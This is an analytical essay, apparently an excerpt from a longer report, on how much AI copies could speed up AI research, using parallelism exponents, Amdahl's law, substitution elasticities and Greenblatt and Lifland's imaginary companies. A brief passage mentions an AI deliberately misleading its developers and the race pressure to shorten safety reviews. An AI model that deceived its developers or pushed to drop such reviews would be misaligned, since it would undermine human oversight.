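The result depends heavily on how the company divides the 900-fold increase in thinking between numbers and speed:

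| How the company gets 900 times as much thinking | Rate of software progress |
|---|---|
| 900 times as many copies, at human speed | 7.7× |
| 30 times as many copies, 30 times as fast | 15× |
| The same number of copies, 900 times as fast | 30× |

λ affects only the headcount, so changing it leaves the factor of 5.5 from speed the same. The combined figure of 15 falls to about 11 if λ is 0.4, and doubles to 30 if λ is 1, which removes the penalty.

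However, the main equation in the same paper puts λ somewhere else:

rate of software progress ∝ (labour^α × experiment compute^(1 − α))^λ

Here λ applies to all research input, and labour is a single total, whether it comes from more copies or faster ones. A 900-fold increase in labour then speeds up progress by a factor of 900^0.3, or 7.7, about half the figure from the other calculation. Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) also applies λ to labour and compute together.

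The main equation's penalty on extra compute makes sense, because two experiments can duplicate each other just as two people can. Its penalty on speed makes less sense, because a researcher who thinks faster does not start duplicating her own work. This may distort the results less after the first speed-up, since the estimate that Davidson and Houlden quote for later gains has the number of copies growing a thousandfold and their speed only fourfold. For the first speed-up, where half of the increase (on a logarithmic scale) comes from speed, applying λ to headcount alone seems better.

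In their simulations, Davidson and Houlden draw the product λα from a range of 0.15 to 0.6. If α is 0.5, λ is between 0.3 and 1.2, so the range includes both a severe penalty and none.

### When speed is worth its price

A simple calculation shows when a company with a fixed budget should run fewer, faster AI copies. Suppose thinking *s* times as fast multiplies the price of a unit of work by *s*^γ. If γ is 0, extra speed doesn't change the price, and if γ is 1, a unit of work done ten times as fast costs ten times as much.

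A fast copy also does *s* times as many units of work per hour, so its hourly cost rises by a factor of *s* × *s*^γ = *s*^(1 + γ), and the number of copies that the budget can pay for falls by the same factor. Useful labour is therefore proportional to

*s* × (*s*^−(1 + γ))^λ = *s*^(1 − λ(1 + γ))

This increases with speed as long as the exponent is positive, meaning γ is below 1/λ − 1. The value of α does not affect the choice, because it applies equally to both options.

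If λ is 0.6, faster copies are worth buying only when γ is below 0.67, so tenfold speed is worth up to 10^0.67, or about 4.6, times the normal price per unit of work. Suppose a company can afford 1,000 copies at normal speed, which provide 1,000^0.6, or about 63, units of useful labour. If tenfold speed triples the price per unit of work, each fast copy costs 30 times as much per hour, so the company can run 33 of them. They do only a third as much work but provide 10 × 33^0.6, or about 82, units of useful labour. If tenfold speed instead costs six times as much per unit of work, the company can run only about 17 fast copies, which provide about 54 units of useful labour, less than the 1,000 slow copies would.

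| λ | Highest price per unit worth paying for tenfold speed |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 32× |
| 0.6 | 4.6× |
| 0.7 | 2.7× |
| 0.9 | 1.3× |

Whether extra speed is worth its price depends heavily on λ, which nobody knows well. The fast modes on sale in late 2026 cost twice as much per token for up to 2.5 times the speed. They are worth buying if λ is below about 0.57, so at Davidson and Houlden's value of 0.6 they are slightly too expensive.

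If λ falls as the workforce grows, speed is worth more to a company that already has many copies. With Greenblatt and Lifland's exponents, 200,000 copies at normal speed provide about as much useful labour as 800 copies that think ten times as fast. The company could pay 250 times as much per hour for each fast copy, or 25 times as much per unit of work, and be no worse off.

This calculation is only an illustration. It leaves out waiting time, and a copy that spends half its day waiting for experiments gets much less than ten times as much done when it thinks ten times as fast. It also assumes that price rises smoothly with speed and that speed has no upper limit, but every kind of hardware has a top speed.

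### Whether copies work together better than people

The values of λ given above describe people, and AI copies may differ in ways that raise or lower it. Copies should find it easier to coordinate. A human team spends months training a new member, whereas a new copy can start with everything in its predecessor's working memory. Copies can also share code and complete experiment logs, and read them much faster than people. Trammell expects that replacing people with AI systems could cause a large one-time jump in the number of researchers who can usefully work together. Davidson and Houlden suggest that copies might eventually share their internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it thinks, instead of putting everything into words. They guess that better coordination could make large teams 3 to 10 times more capable.

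However, copies of one model have the same training and tend to have the same ideas. Given 100 ideas to choose from, copies with identical tastes might all choose the same five, duplicating more work than people who choose at random. Trammell argues that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than Einstein and Niels Bohr, who disagreed with each other. Greenblatt and Lifland accept that copies could each match the best human researchers and still do worse than a varied group of people, but their scenario assumes that developers have solved this problem.

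One copy of a model can keep the others from duplicating work by listing ideas and assigning each copy a different one, which takes almost no extra effort. But because the list comes from one model, it may leave out ideas that a differently trained model would produce. Trammell thinks developers could eventually train copies to differ from each other more than people do, since they can alter a neural network much more freely than a brain.

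Coordinating perfectly and never duplicating work doesn't help copies with steps that have to happen in order. Three such copies working at human speed still need 9 days to finish the project in the diagram.

### Experiments with teams of AI agents

Several groups have tested whether teams of AI agents do better than a single agent. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team, using nine models and six sets of tasks. The single agent and each team had the same total number of reasoning steps, so each team member had fewer. If dividing work had no drawbacks, the teams should have done about as well as the single agent.

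The results varied widely with the task. In financial analysis, a team with a coordinator scored 81% higher than a single agent, because its members could look into news, company filings and other sources separately. In a planning task based on the game Minecraft, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. To build one object, a single agent looked up the recipe, put the materials in place and made it. The team had one agent find the recipe and another check the materials, although a single agent could see both at once. On software engineering tasks, which are closest to AI research, the teams did 2% to 15% worse.

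Coordination also added overhead, which Kim and colleagues put at 58% for agents that worked separately and 515% for teams that combined a coordinator with direct discussion. Teams also tended to do worse when a single agent could already solve more than 45% of the tasks. This suggests that the teams' advantage may shrink as models improve, at least on tasks of a fixed difficulty. But the software tests used only 20 problems each. The study also gives no value for λ, because it measured success under a fixed budget, not how much sooner a team finishes with a larger one.

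Adding agents can also make results worse when they share a model. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), performance first rose with the number of agents and then fell. The number of tokens grew with the square of the number of agents, much as the number of pairs of people does in a human team. On logical reasoning, the accuracy of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B fell by 27% when the number of agents increased from one to eight.

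Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured how much copies repeat each other. They used a formula from survey statistics, where it corrects for people who give similar answers because they live in the same place. If ρ is the correlation between the answers of any two agents, a team of *N* agents is worth

effective team size = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

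independent ones. With ρ at 0.5, 30 agents are worth 1.9, and no number of agents is worth more than 2. In their main tests, groups of up to 30 copies of a small model answered questions and then debated the answers. Depending on the subject, the effective size of a debating team levelled off at between 1.2 and 1.8. On difficult arithmetic problems, 30 copies that revised their answers without seeing each other's were worth about 6, so the debate had removed most of the variety.

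Mixing models from three developers raised the limit, for example from about 1.2 to 1.9 on one set of questions. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) similarly found that the gain from each additional identical agent soon fell almost to zero. The paper explains this by the number of non-redundant sources of information in a team. A company that wants many AI researchers may therefore do better with several different models than with more copies of its best one, provided the others are good enough.

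Bertalanič and Fortuna tested mostly small models on questions with one correct answer, where good agents ought to agree. They found the strongest agreement in a model that answered 87% of the questions correctly on its own. Their results therefore don't show that 30 AI researchers are worth fewer than two. In research, a manager would give the agents different questions, and agreement would matter mainly when they chose what to try.

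Dividing up work can also cause problems. When two coding agents change the same program at the same time, each can break what the other has written. *Claim Plane* (2026) tested a system that makes agents declare their intended changes before they write anything, and holds back those that might interfere with others. It more than doubled the share of task pairs that succeeded, and matched the results of agents that always took turns. But it did so by making the agents take turns in nearly every case, even when their work would not have clashed. A more selective version let more agents work at once, but in over half of the runs it blocked changes that they had not declared in advance.

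None of these experiments measured how the pace of AI research depends on the number of researchers. Trammell, who writes that this has barely been studied, proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and measuring how far each group gets in a fixed time. Keeping the time fixed would help distinguish the inefficiency of working in parallel from the tendency of later improvements to be harder to find. Now that fast modes are on sale, a laboratory could also run groups of the same size at different speeds to compare the value of speed and numbers directly.

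## What faster thinking does not speed up

An AI system that thinks 50 times as fast as a person still has to wait for its experiments to finish. A company's chips can also run only so many experiments in a month, however many researchers have ideas to test. More chips allow more experiments but often do little to shorten each one, so the length of each experiment and the number that can be run limit research separately.

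### Waiting for results

Computer scientists use Amdahl's law to work out how much faster a program runs when engineers speed up only part of it. The same sum works for a research project. If waiting takes up a share *w* of the project and everything else goes *s* times as fast, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ( *w* + (1 − *w*) / *s* )

Suppose a project takes a person ten weeks, five of them spent waiting for chips. An AI that thinks 50 times as fast does the other five weeks' work in 0.1 weeks, so the project takes 5.1 weeks, which is about twice as fast. If only two of the ten weeks are spent waiting, the other eight shrink to 0.16 weeks, and the project goes about 4.6 times as fast.

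| Share of the project spent waiting | Thinking 10× as fast | Thinking 50× as fast | Unlimited thinking speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2× |
| 20% | 3.6× | 4.6× | 5× |
| 5% | 6.9× | 14.5× | 20× |
| 1% | 9.2× | 34× | 100× |

If waiting takes up half of a project's time at human speed, moving from 10 to 50 times human thinking speed shortens the project by only another 7%, so a company would have little reason to pay much for the extra speed.

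There is little public evidence on what share of their time AI researchers spend waiting for experiments. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* lists it as an open question. The share would probably change anyway once the researchers were faster. People lose little by letting an experiment run overnight, but an AI copy that finishes its own part in minutes has good reason to use shorter experiments, put more chips on each one, or look at partial results early.

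A copy can also work on another project while it waits. This gets more done per month if the chips have spare capacity for the extra experiments, but it doesn't finish the first project any sooner.

### Why large training runs take months

A training run is a long series of steps that have to happen in order. In each step, the chips run a batch of examples through the model and adjust its weights. A run of 500,000 steps at ten seconds each takes 58 days.

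Extra chips can shorten each training step by sharing the batch, until the delays in passing data between them outweigh the gain. They can also process larger batches, which give a more accurate estimate of how to change the weights, so the run needs fewer steps. But once the estimate is accurate enough, doubling the batch uses twice as many chips and saves hardly any steps. Trammell argues more generally that more compute lets a company run more series of experiments at once, but shortening each series takes better technology, such as faster chips.

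A company may run out of chips before it reaches either limit. A run that occupies 100,000 chips for 90 days uses 9 million chip-days, and faster thinking doesn't reduce that number. To finish in 30 days, the company would need 300,000 chips even if nothing were lost to communication, and it would have to take the extra 200,000 from experiments or customers.

Better software can shorten a training run. At the rate of improvement that Chan and colleagues use, the same 90-day run would take about two weeks a year later. So far, companies have mostly used such gains to train more capable models, so their largest runs still take months, but a company in a hurry could use them to finish runs sooner.

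### How well labour can replace chips

Davidson and Houlden's formula for research, in which labour and experiment compute each have a fixed exponent, has no ceiling. With the number of chips held constant, enough extra labour produces any rate of progress. Economists have a more general formula that allows for a ceiling:

research input = [ α*L*^ρ + (1 − α)*K*^ρ ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

*L* is research labour and *K* is experiment compute, both measured relative to their starting levels, so they begin at 1. The weight α plays the same role as the earlier labour exponent. The new parameter, σ, is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a cost-minimising company will use σ% more compute per worker.

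When σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for any shortage of chips. When σ is below 1, the scarcer input caps the result. At σ = 0, labour and compute are like bicycle frames and pairs of wheels, where extra wheels are useless without more frames. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the earlier one with fixed exponents.

The effect of Davidson and Houlden's 900-fold increase in labour depends heavily on σ. With equal weights and fixed compute, research input rises by a factor of 900^0.5 × 1^0.5 = 30 if σ is 1. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1, and research input rises by a factor of 1 / (0.5/900 + 0.5/1), which is just under 2. The second formula is the same as Amdahl's law for a project that spends half its time waiting.

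| σ | Research input with 900× the labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 1× |
| 0.5 | just under 2× | 2× |
| 0.71 | 4.8× | 5.7× |
| 0.83 | 10× | 32× |
| 0.91 | 17× | 1,024× |
| 1 | 30× | no limit |
| 2.58 | about 300× | no limit |

Progress speeds up by less than research input if researchers duplicate each other's work.

The gain from extra labour also depends on the relative weights of compute and labour. In an interview cited by Inference Magazine, Sholto Douglas, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, guessed that ten times as much compute might make the company's Gemini programme five times as fast, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.7 on compute. If labour has the remaining 0.3 and σ is 1, 900 times the labour gives about 8 times the research input. A commenter on *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* expected human researchers with a fifth of their compute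 to make progress about half as fast. That implies an exponent of 0.43 on compute, in which case the same increase in labour gives about 48 times the research input. The commenter expected the same cut in compute to slow automated research about 3.5 times, because the AI researchers would also be running on the chips.

Economists have estimated σ for other industries. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives a range equivalent to σ between about 0.45 and 0.87, which would cap the speed-up at between 2 and 100 times. Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies AI trends, had cited an estimate of 0.7 for American manufacturing, which implies a cap of about 5 or 6 times.

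Forethought doubts that such figures apply to AI research. In the underlying data, the ratio of labour to capital typically varied by a factor of about two, far less than a 900-fold change. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be higher, perhaps because firms need time to reorganise around whatever has become plentiful. Fast AI researchers might reorganise in days. They can also test an idea on a smaller model, an option that has no equivalent in a washing-machine factory.

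On these grounds, the paper puts σ between about 0.83 and 1. It treats a cap below 10 as implausible, and one below 30 as somewhat implausible, given how much unlimited brilliant researchers could try. That is a judgement about the question in dispute, and the paper accepts that a sceptic could simply believe in a low cap. Within the paper's preferred range, the exact value of σ matters little at first but much more as labour grows. With 30 times the labour, research input rises by a factor of 4.1 if σ is 0.83 and 5.5 if σ is 1. With 100,000 times the labour, it rises by a factor of 20 if σ is 0.83 and 316 if σ is 1.

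### What AI companies' spending suggests

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ for AI research itself. They collected figures for OpenAI from 2016, DeepMind from 2014, Anthropic from 2022 and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. This gave them 27 observations, each for one company in one year.

They assumed that every company chooses the mix of people and compute that gets its research done most cheaply. If so, its choices reveal σ:

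ln(research compute per employee) = constant + σ × ln(wage / price of compute)

For example, suppose wages double relative to the price of compute. A company with σ at 2 would use four times as much compute per employee, and one with σ at 0.5 would use only 1.4 times as much. Whitfill and Wu could therefore estimate σ from how strongly companies had responded to changes in relative prices.

Whitfill and Wu took headcounts from PitchBook, a business database, and compute prices from the rental rates of the chips each company probably used. They took wages from financial statements where they could, and from job advertisements and salary websites elsewhere. Spending on research compute was the hardest to find. According to a news report, OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year.

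The basic calculation gave σ = 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for uncertainty in the data. Taken at face value, this means labour can replace compute very easily.

They then tried a version in which researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models, and raw compute matters only because it allows those experiments. The number of such experiments is proportional to research compute divided by training compute. This version gave σ = −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, or 0.42 when uncertainty in the data is included. The formula doesn't allow a negative σ, but zero is within one standard error of the estimate. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. In the table above, the earlier estimate gives 300 times as much research input, while a σ of zero gives no gain.

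They conflict because compute became cheaper while large experiments became more expensive. If the price of an arithmetic operation falls to a tenth while the largest training runs grow a hundredfold, an experiment at a fixed fraction of the largest run's size costs ten times as much as before. Over the same years, companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. If research depends on the number of arithmetic operations, companies bought so many more as the price fell that compute's share of the budget rose, as they would if compute easily replaced people. But if research depends on near-frontier experiments, companies spent a larger share on these even as they became more expensive, as they would if people were a poor replacement for them.

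Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which version is right. The basic version has better data. But if it were correct, adding the size of training runs to the calculation should not have changed the answer, and doing so changed the answer completely.

The assumption about research compute weakens the near-frontier version most. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes, so the data contain no variation in one of the two inputs. The estimate then depends on whether companies employed fewer people when labour became relatively expensive, given the size of their training runs. Whitfill and Wu warn that the estimate could be badly wrong.

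*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's 2024 research and development compute went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. That is a nine-to-one ratio of experiments to training, whereas Whitfill and Wu assumed one to three. Assuming the wrong ratio does not matter if the real one stayed the same throughout, but no one outside the companies knows whether it did.

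The headcounts also include sales and operations staff, and fast-growing companies may not have had the mix of people and chips they wanted. Like past estimates of λ, the results are more relevant to adding researchers than to speeding them up.

Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive and list no other estimate for AI research. They suggest that companies randomly assign different amounts of labour and compute to research teams, or run the same experiment more cheaply with AI labour. An even cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

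The survey would probably reveal little about σ. With equal weights, doubling the number of researchers multiplies research input by 1.41 if σ is 1 and by 1.33 if σ is 0.5, and few managers could tell the difference. A trial with 30 times the AI labour would be far more informative, because it would multiply research input by 5.5 if σ is 1 and by 1.9 if σ is 0.5.

Other recent work leaves the question open. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) mentions experiment compute as a possible bottleneck but leaves it for later research. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, measured what AI agents achieve per dollar on a small training problem, but it combined the costs of reasoning and experiments into one total.

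### Whether only the largest experiments count

The argument for a low σ depends heavily on the need for near-frontier experiments. Small tests can mislead, so a company needs larger ones before it risks a big training run. If OpenAI's experiments in 2024 used nine times as much compute as its final training runs, that was enough for about 900 experiments that each used a hundredth as much as those runs. Neither a thousand times as many researchers nor better algorithms would have made room for more, as long as the researchers insisted on testing at that scale.

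Some evidence suggests that scale matters this much. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Gundlach and others that algorithmic progress in the main phase of training was 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale, or about 8-fold and 98-fold over five years. Researchers who could no longer enlarge their training runs might therefore lose much of the progress they were used to. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes this kind of argument as suggestive but the evidence for it as shaky.

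One reply is that researchers can learn more from small experiments. If they could reliably predict large-scale results from tests a thousandth of the size, they could run a thousand times as many. Developers already make such predictions, and abundant labour could help them find out which small tests are reliable. But the predictions get riskier as the gap in size grows, and researchers still have to run some large experiments to check them.

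Researchers can also waste fewer experiments. Suppose a laboratory has enough chips to run 100 experiments, bugs ruin 20 of them, and one in 20 of the rest finds an improvement, for a total of four. If more careful checking removed the bugs, there would be five improvements. If better judgement also raised the success rate to one in five, there would be 20. And if researchers could recognise half of the experiments as failures a quarter of the way through and stop them, the same chips could run 160 experiments and find 32 improvements, eight times as many as at the start. These numbers are invented, but gains of this kind have a limit. Even if every experiment worked, the laboratory would get 100 improvements, 25 times as many as at the start, unless it found ways to test several ideas at once.

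A company could also stop enlarging its training runs and look for algorithms that work well at the size it can afford, as university groups already do. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that algorithms may have improved more at large scale because companies were building ever larger models and wanted algorithms to suit them. If so, researchers with a fixed number of chips might find plenty of improvements of a different kind. Keeping training runs the same size would also change what counts as near-frontier, since the frontier would no longer move.

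Experiments need less compute as software improves. If the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls sixfold in a year, the same chips can run six times as many experiments on models of that ability. Forethought argues that this undermines the objection, because the supply of experiments would grow along with the supply of labour. *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process* makes a related criticism of the constant-elasticity formula, which describes a single period and leaves out how accumulated improvements make the same chips more productive later. The reply is weaker for the first months of automated research, when the software has improved little.

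Forethought also points out that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute over the past ten years, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen. If those experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it didn't. This counts strongly against a σ of zero, because at zero, adding researchers could not have made up for the lost experiments. It counts less against a value like 0.7, because the large rise in the number of researchers could then have helped make up for them. The leading companies also came to own a larger share of the world's chips, so the number of large experiments they could run may not have fallen.

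### Thinking longer between experiments

While a one-day experiment runs, an AI that thinks 50 times as fast does 50 days' worth of thinking. People disagree about how much that helps.

Sceptics argue that AI research has plenty of ideas but too few experimental results. Douglas said that researchers have long lists of things to try, and that ideas which ought to work often don't. Nobody can reliably calculate in advance whether a change will improve a large model. If there are already more ideas than the available chips can test, a researcher who adds equally good ones contributes nothing. Inference Magazine concludes that a company should not run AI researchers until their ideas are better than those of its best people, because running them would take chips away from experiments.

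That conclusion seems too strong, because researchers do more than supply ideas. In the same interview, Douglas described much of the job as working out why something failed and what test would reveal the reason. A fast AI could read every log from a failed run, while a person might look at a few graphs. It could also catch bugs before a run starts. Both would save chip time, even if the AI had no original ideas.

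Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher rather than its median one. The median answer was six times. If that is right, the quality of thinking matters a lot even when experiments are scarce. But the survey is evidence about better thinking rather than faster thinking, and a mediocre researcher with 50 days to consider a result may not match the best one with one day.

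In principle, enough thinking could replace experiments completely, because a researcher could do a neural network's arithmetic in her head. For an AI this would be wasteful, since thinking through the arithmetic would take far more chips than running it directly.

A rough calculation shows what each side must assume about the benefit of extra thinking. Fifty times as much thinking is about 5.6 doublings. If each doubling raised the number of improvements per experiment by 10%, fifty times as much thinking would yield 1.7 times as many improvements per experiment. At 25% per doubling, it would yield 3.5 times as many. Nobody knows the real figure, but a laboratory could measure it by giving AI agents the same chips for experiments and varying how much they reason between experiments.

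### Tasks that AI does poorly

Experiments are one case of a more general problem. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025), which covers all kinds of research, treats a project as a set of tasks that must all be done, some by people and some by machines. The tasks that improve least end up determining how fast the project moves.

In Jones's main example, one third of research spending goes to machines and two thirds to people, and the tasks combine as in Amdahl's law. If the machines become infinitely good at what they already do, progress per dollar rises only 2.25-fold. Research becomes 1.5 times as fast because the machine tasks no longer slow it down, and spending the money saved on the people's tasks gives another factor of 1.5. If only half of the machine tasks become infinitely good, because the rest involve equipment such as microscopes, progress per dollar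 rises only 1.44-fold.

AI can also take over tasks from people, and this matters more than getting better at the tasks it already has:

| Share of people's tasks that AI takes over | Largest possible gain in progress per dollar |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25× |
| 25% | 4× |
| 50% | 9× |
| 90% | 225× |

These limits are generous because they assume every laboratory machine becomes infinitely productive. In AI research, that would include the chips that run the experiments.

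Jones suggests checking whether progress in a field exploded when some important task became vastly easier. A computer can finish in a minute a calculation that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, but economists' understanding of the economy has not advanced nearly as fast. AI research may be different, since fast arithmetic is much of what made modern AI possible. An earlier study of hundreds of fields by Ahmadpoor and Jones found a typical value equivalent to σ = 0.5, but it looked at how people's contributions combine in teams, not how human and machine work combine.

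Jones expects very capable AI to multiply progress enormously in fields that are almost entirely cognitive, such as pure mathematics and software design, but much less in fields that rely heavily on experiments. AI research involves both kinds of work. An AI can rewrite code to run faster and check the result in seconds, but testing a new model design may take weeks of training.

Cunningham and colleagues expect progress in spurts, as AI quickly improves the parts that are easy to check and is then held back by the parts that are harder to check. If AI eliminates nearly all of one half of a training run's compute but can't reduce the other half, the run still needs at least half its original compute. Some parts also have little room for improvement. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed.

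### Data, human approval and safety review

Better training data accounts for some of what forecasters count as software progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument by the researcher Beren Millidge that better data accounts for most of this progress. Faster thinking lets AI systems filter text, write practice problems and mark the answers more quickly, but it can't speed up a laboratory measurement or make next month's customer complaints available sooner. However, Cunningham and colleagues also cite work suggesting that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the data they have, in which case data may not become a serious limit.

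People may also insist on checking what AI researchers do. For example, a company may want a person to approve any large use of chips. Jones thinks AI systems able to verify their own work could reduce the need for human checks. Self-checking would help more with honest mistakes than with concerns that the AI is deliberately misleading its developers.

Safety reviews have a similar effect. Suppose a company takes 26 weeks to develop a new model, including two weeks in which people test it for dangerous behaviour and decide whether to use it. If AI makes the other 24 weeks of work go 50 times as fast, the whole cycle takes about two and a half weeks, which is more than ten times as fast as before, but the review now takes up 80% of the time. Dropping the review would make development another five times as fast, so a company in a close race would be under much more pressure to cut the review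 short than it is today.

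## How large the first speed-up could be

The first speed-up is the factor by which software progress quickens when AI researchers replace human ones, before the AI researchers' own improvements make them faster or better. No company has yet made that replacement, so forecasters have estimated the factor from thought experiments, interviews with AI researchers and lists of the savings that abundant labour would allow. Their estimates range from about 2 to 417, partly because they assume different AI workforces. A workforce of 30 copies of each current employee, all thinking 30 times as fast as a person, would probably achieve less than a workforce of 200,000 copies of the world's best researchers working 50 times as fast.

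### Three imaginary companies

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland compare three companies that try to improve AI algorithms. All three have the same total compute, equal to 10 million H100 chips running for a year, but very different amounts of time and labour.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
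| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median at a leading AI company | Similar to leading AI companies after rapid hiring | Level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute, in chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

NormalCorp is a leading AI company of the near future. SlowCorp has a fifth as many people, none of them outstanding, and only one week to work, but it has enough chips to do as much computing in that week as NormalCorp's chips do in a year. AutomatedCorp represents a company that has automated its research. The table lists it as having 50 years because its AI copies work for one calendar year at 50 times human speed. It has 10 million chips, but the table lists 200,000 because the chips do only a fiftieth as much computing in an hour of a copy's work as in an hour of a person's.

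Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year, or about five weeks, to match what SlowCorp does in its week. NormalCorp would then make at least ten times as much progress in its full year. They argue that going from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is a similar change, since working time again grows fiftyfold, the workforce gets larger and better, and total compute stays the same. Unless today's amount of research labour happens to be special, the gain should also be roughly tenfold or more. Their best guess is about twentyfold.

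The argument has force only for people who think SlowCorp would do badly. Someone who believes that 800 median researchers with enough chips could achieve nearly as much in a week can consistently expect little from automation. Anyone who expects both that SlowCorp would do badly and that automation would add little has to explain why extra labour stops being useful at about the level companies have now. Greenblatt and Lifland imagine aliens who have as much compute as humans but think 50 times more slowly, and whose researchers are only as good as the median human researcher. For these aliens, automation would be like moving from SlowCorp to NormalCorp. Humans can't easily tell whether they are in the same position as the aliens.

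A simple formula gives similar numbers. With equal weights on labour and compute, and the parallel exponents Greenblatt and Lifland assume, NormalCorp makes about 12 times as much progress as SlowCorp, and AutomatedCorp about 13 times as much as NormalCorp. Both figures leave out differences in quality.

### Whether the two steps are alike

Taking labour away from an AI company may reduce its productivity much more than adding labour would raise it, because companies choose how much to spend on salaries and on chips, and have presumably found a reasonable balance. Similarly, a farmer would grow far less wheat with a hundredth of the usual water, but hardly any more with a hundred times as much. If σ, the elasticity of substitution, is 0.5 instead of 1, then by the same calculation NormalCorp is 78 times as productive as SlowCorp, but AutomatedCorp is only twice as productive as NormalCorp.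 The symmetry premise therefore comes close to assuming that σ is near 1, which is much of what people disagree about.

Greenblatt and Lifland raise the wheat example but doubt that it matters much. Research compute grew more than ten-million-fold in the 12 years after AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, so AI research can evidently work with a wide range of inputs. They also point out that companies can't buy faster employees, or much better ones, at any price. Companies therefore haven't adjusted their employees' thinking speed to suit their chips.

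A commenter objected that the scarce input may be near-frontier experiments, whose number did not grow ten-million-fold. A reply suggested that AutomatedCorp could aim for a smaller model. If it designed its algorithms for a training run of about 10²⁵ operations, it might give up a factor of a thousand in training compute, which the reply equated with a bit over four years of algorithmic progress. A company moving at 20 times the normal pace would make that up in about three months, while one moving at three times the normal pace would need well over a year.

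Another commenter raises a stronger objection, that SlowCorp has the wrong methods for its resources. It has 625,000 chips for every researcher, and today's methods offer no sensible way to use that many. A normal large training run would not even finish within the week. But if AI research had always had so many chips and so few people, researchers would have developed different methods. They would have built training runs that finish in a day, automated the search for good training settings, and started earlier on models that reason at length before answering. Part of SlowCorp's trouble therefore comes from this mismatch, and that part is not evidence of how much a company would gain from more labour.

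Greenblatt and Lifland's point about the growth of compute comes closest to answering the objection, but the commenter notes that this growth was gradual and gave researchers time to adapt. The objection removes much of the evidence for a large speed-up, because the fair comparison is with a SlowCorp that has had years to adapt, and the commenter could not form any intuition about how such a company would do. It is not a reason to expect a small speed-up, though. AutomatedCorp would face a mismatch too, but the commenter concedes that it would have plenty of labour to develop new methods.

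The size of AutomatedCorp's workforce matters less than it might seem. One commenter preferred an estimate of a 10-fold speed-up to one of 20, because a thousand research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times over. The scenario's falling parallel exponent already accounts for some of this duplication. A reply added that even with a parallel exponent of 0.4, having 50 times as many workers has the same effect as a fivefold increase in speed, and the copies are also 50 times as fast. If the extra copies contributed nothing, the simple formula would still give a speed-up of about 7.

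The one-week deadline adds its own problems, because people need time to start a project and to switch between tasks. One commenter also kept thinking about the delays in moving data between so many chips. Greenblatt and Lifland suggest ignoring such delays, or giving SlowCorp two weeks with the same total compute. Another suggestion was to imagine that SlowCorp has 10 million chips that each run 50 times as fast. Fifty years of uninterrupted work might have a similar advantage over one year, but Greenblatt and Lifland accept that going from a year to a week is probably a bigger handicap.

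The changes in quality don't match either, because SlowCorp loses its best people while AutomatedCorp raises everyone to their level. If a few exceptional researchers are responsible for most of the progress, losing them slows research more than having thousands of them speeds it up. Greenblatt and Lifland could have made the changes match by giving AutomatedCorp some researchers far better than any human, but they thought people would find that harder to judge.

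### What AI researchers expect

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine replacing each person at their company with 30 AI copies that had the same skills but worked 30 times as fast. Compute for experiments and training would keep growing as before, and the company would have extra chips to run the copies. The interviewers asked how long it would take, under these conditions, to make several years' worth of ordinary AI progress.

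| Researcher | Shortest period they estimated | Longest period they estimated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years' progress in 2 years (1.5×) | 30 years' in 10 (3×) |
| 2 | 5 years' progress in 18 months (3.3×) | same |
| 3 | 60 years' progress in 3 years (20×) | same |
| 4 | 3 years' progress in 0.3 years (10×) | 10 years' in 3 or 4 (about 3×) |
| 5 | 3 years' progress in 1 year (3×) | 10 years' in 1 or 2 (5× to 10×) |

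The answers for the shortest periods have a geometric mean of 5. The answers for longer periods are less useful here because they also include what happens after the first speed-up. The fourth researcher expected progress to slow down again, and the first and fifth expected it to get faster.

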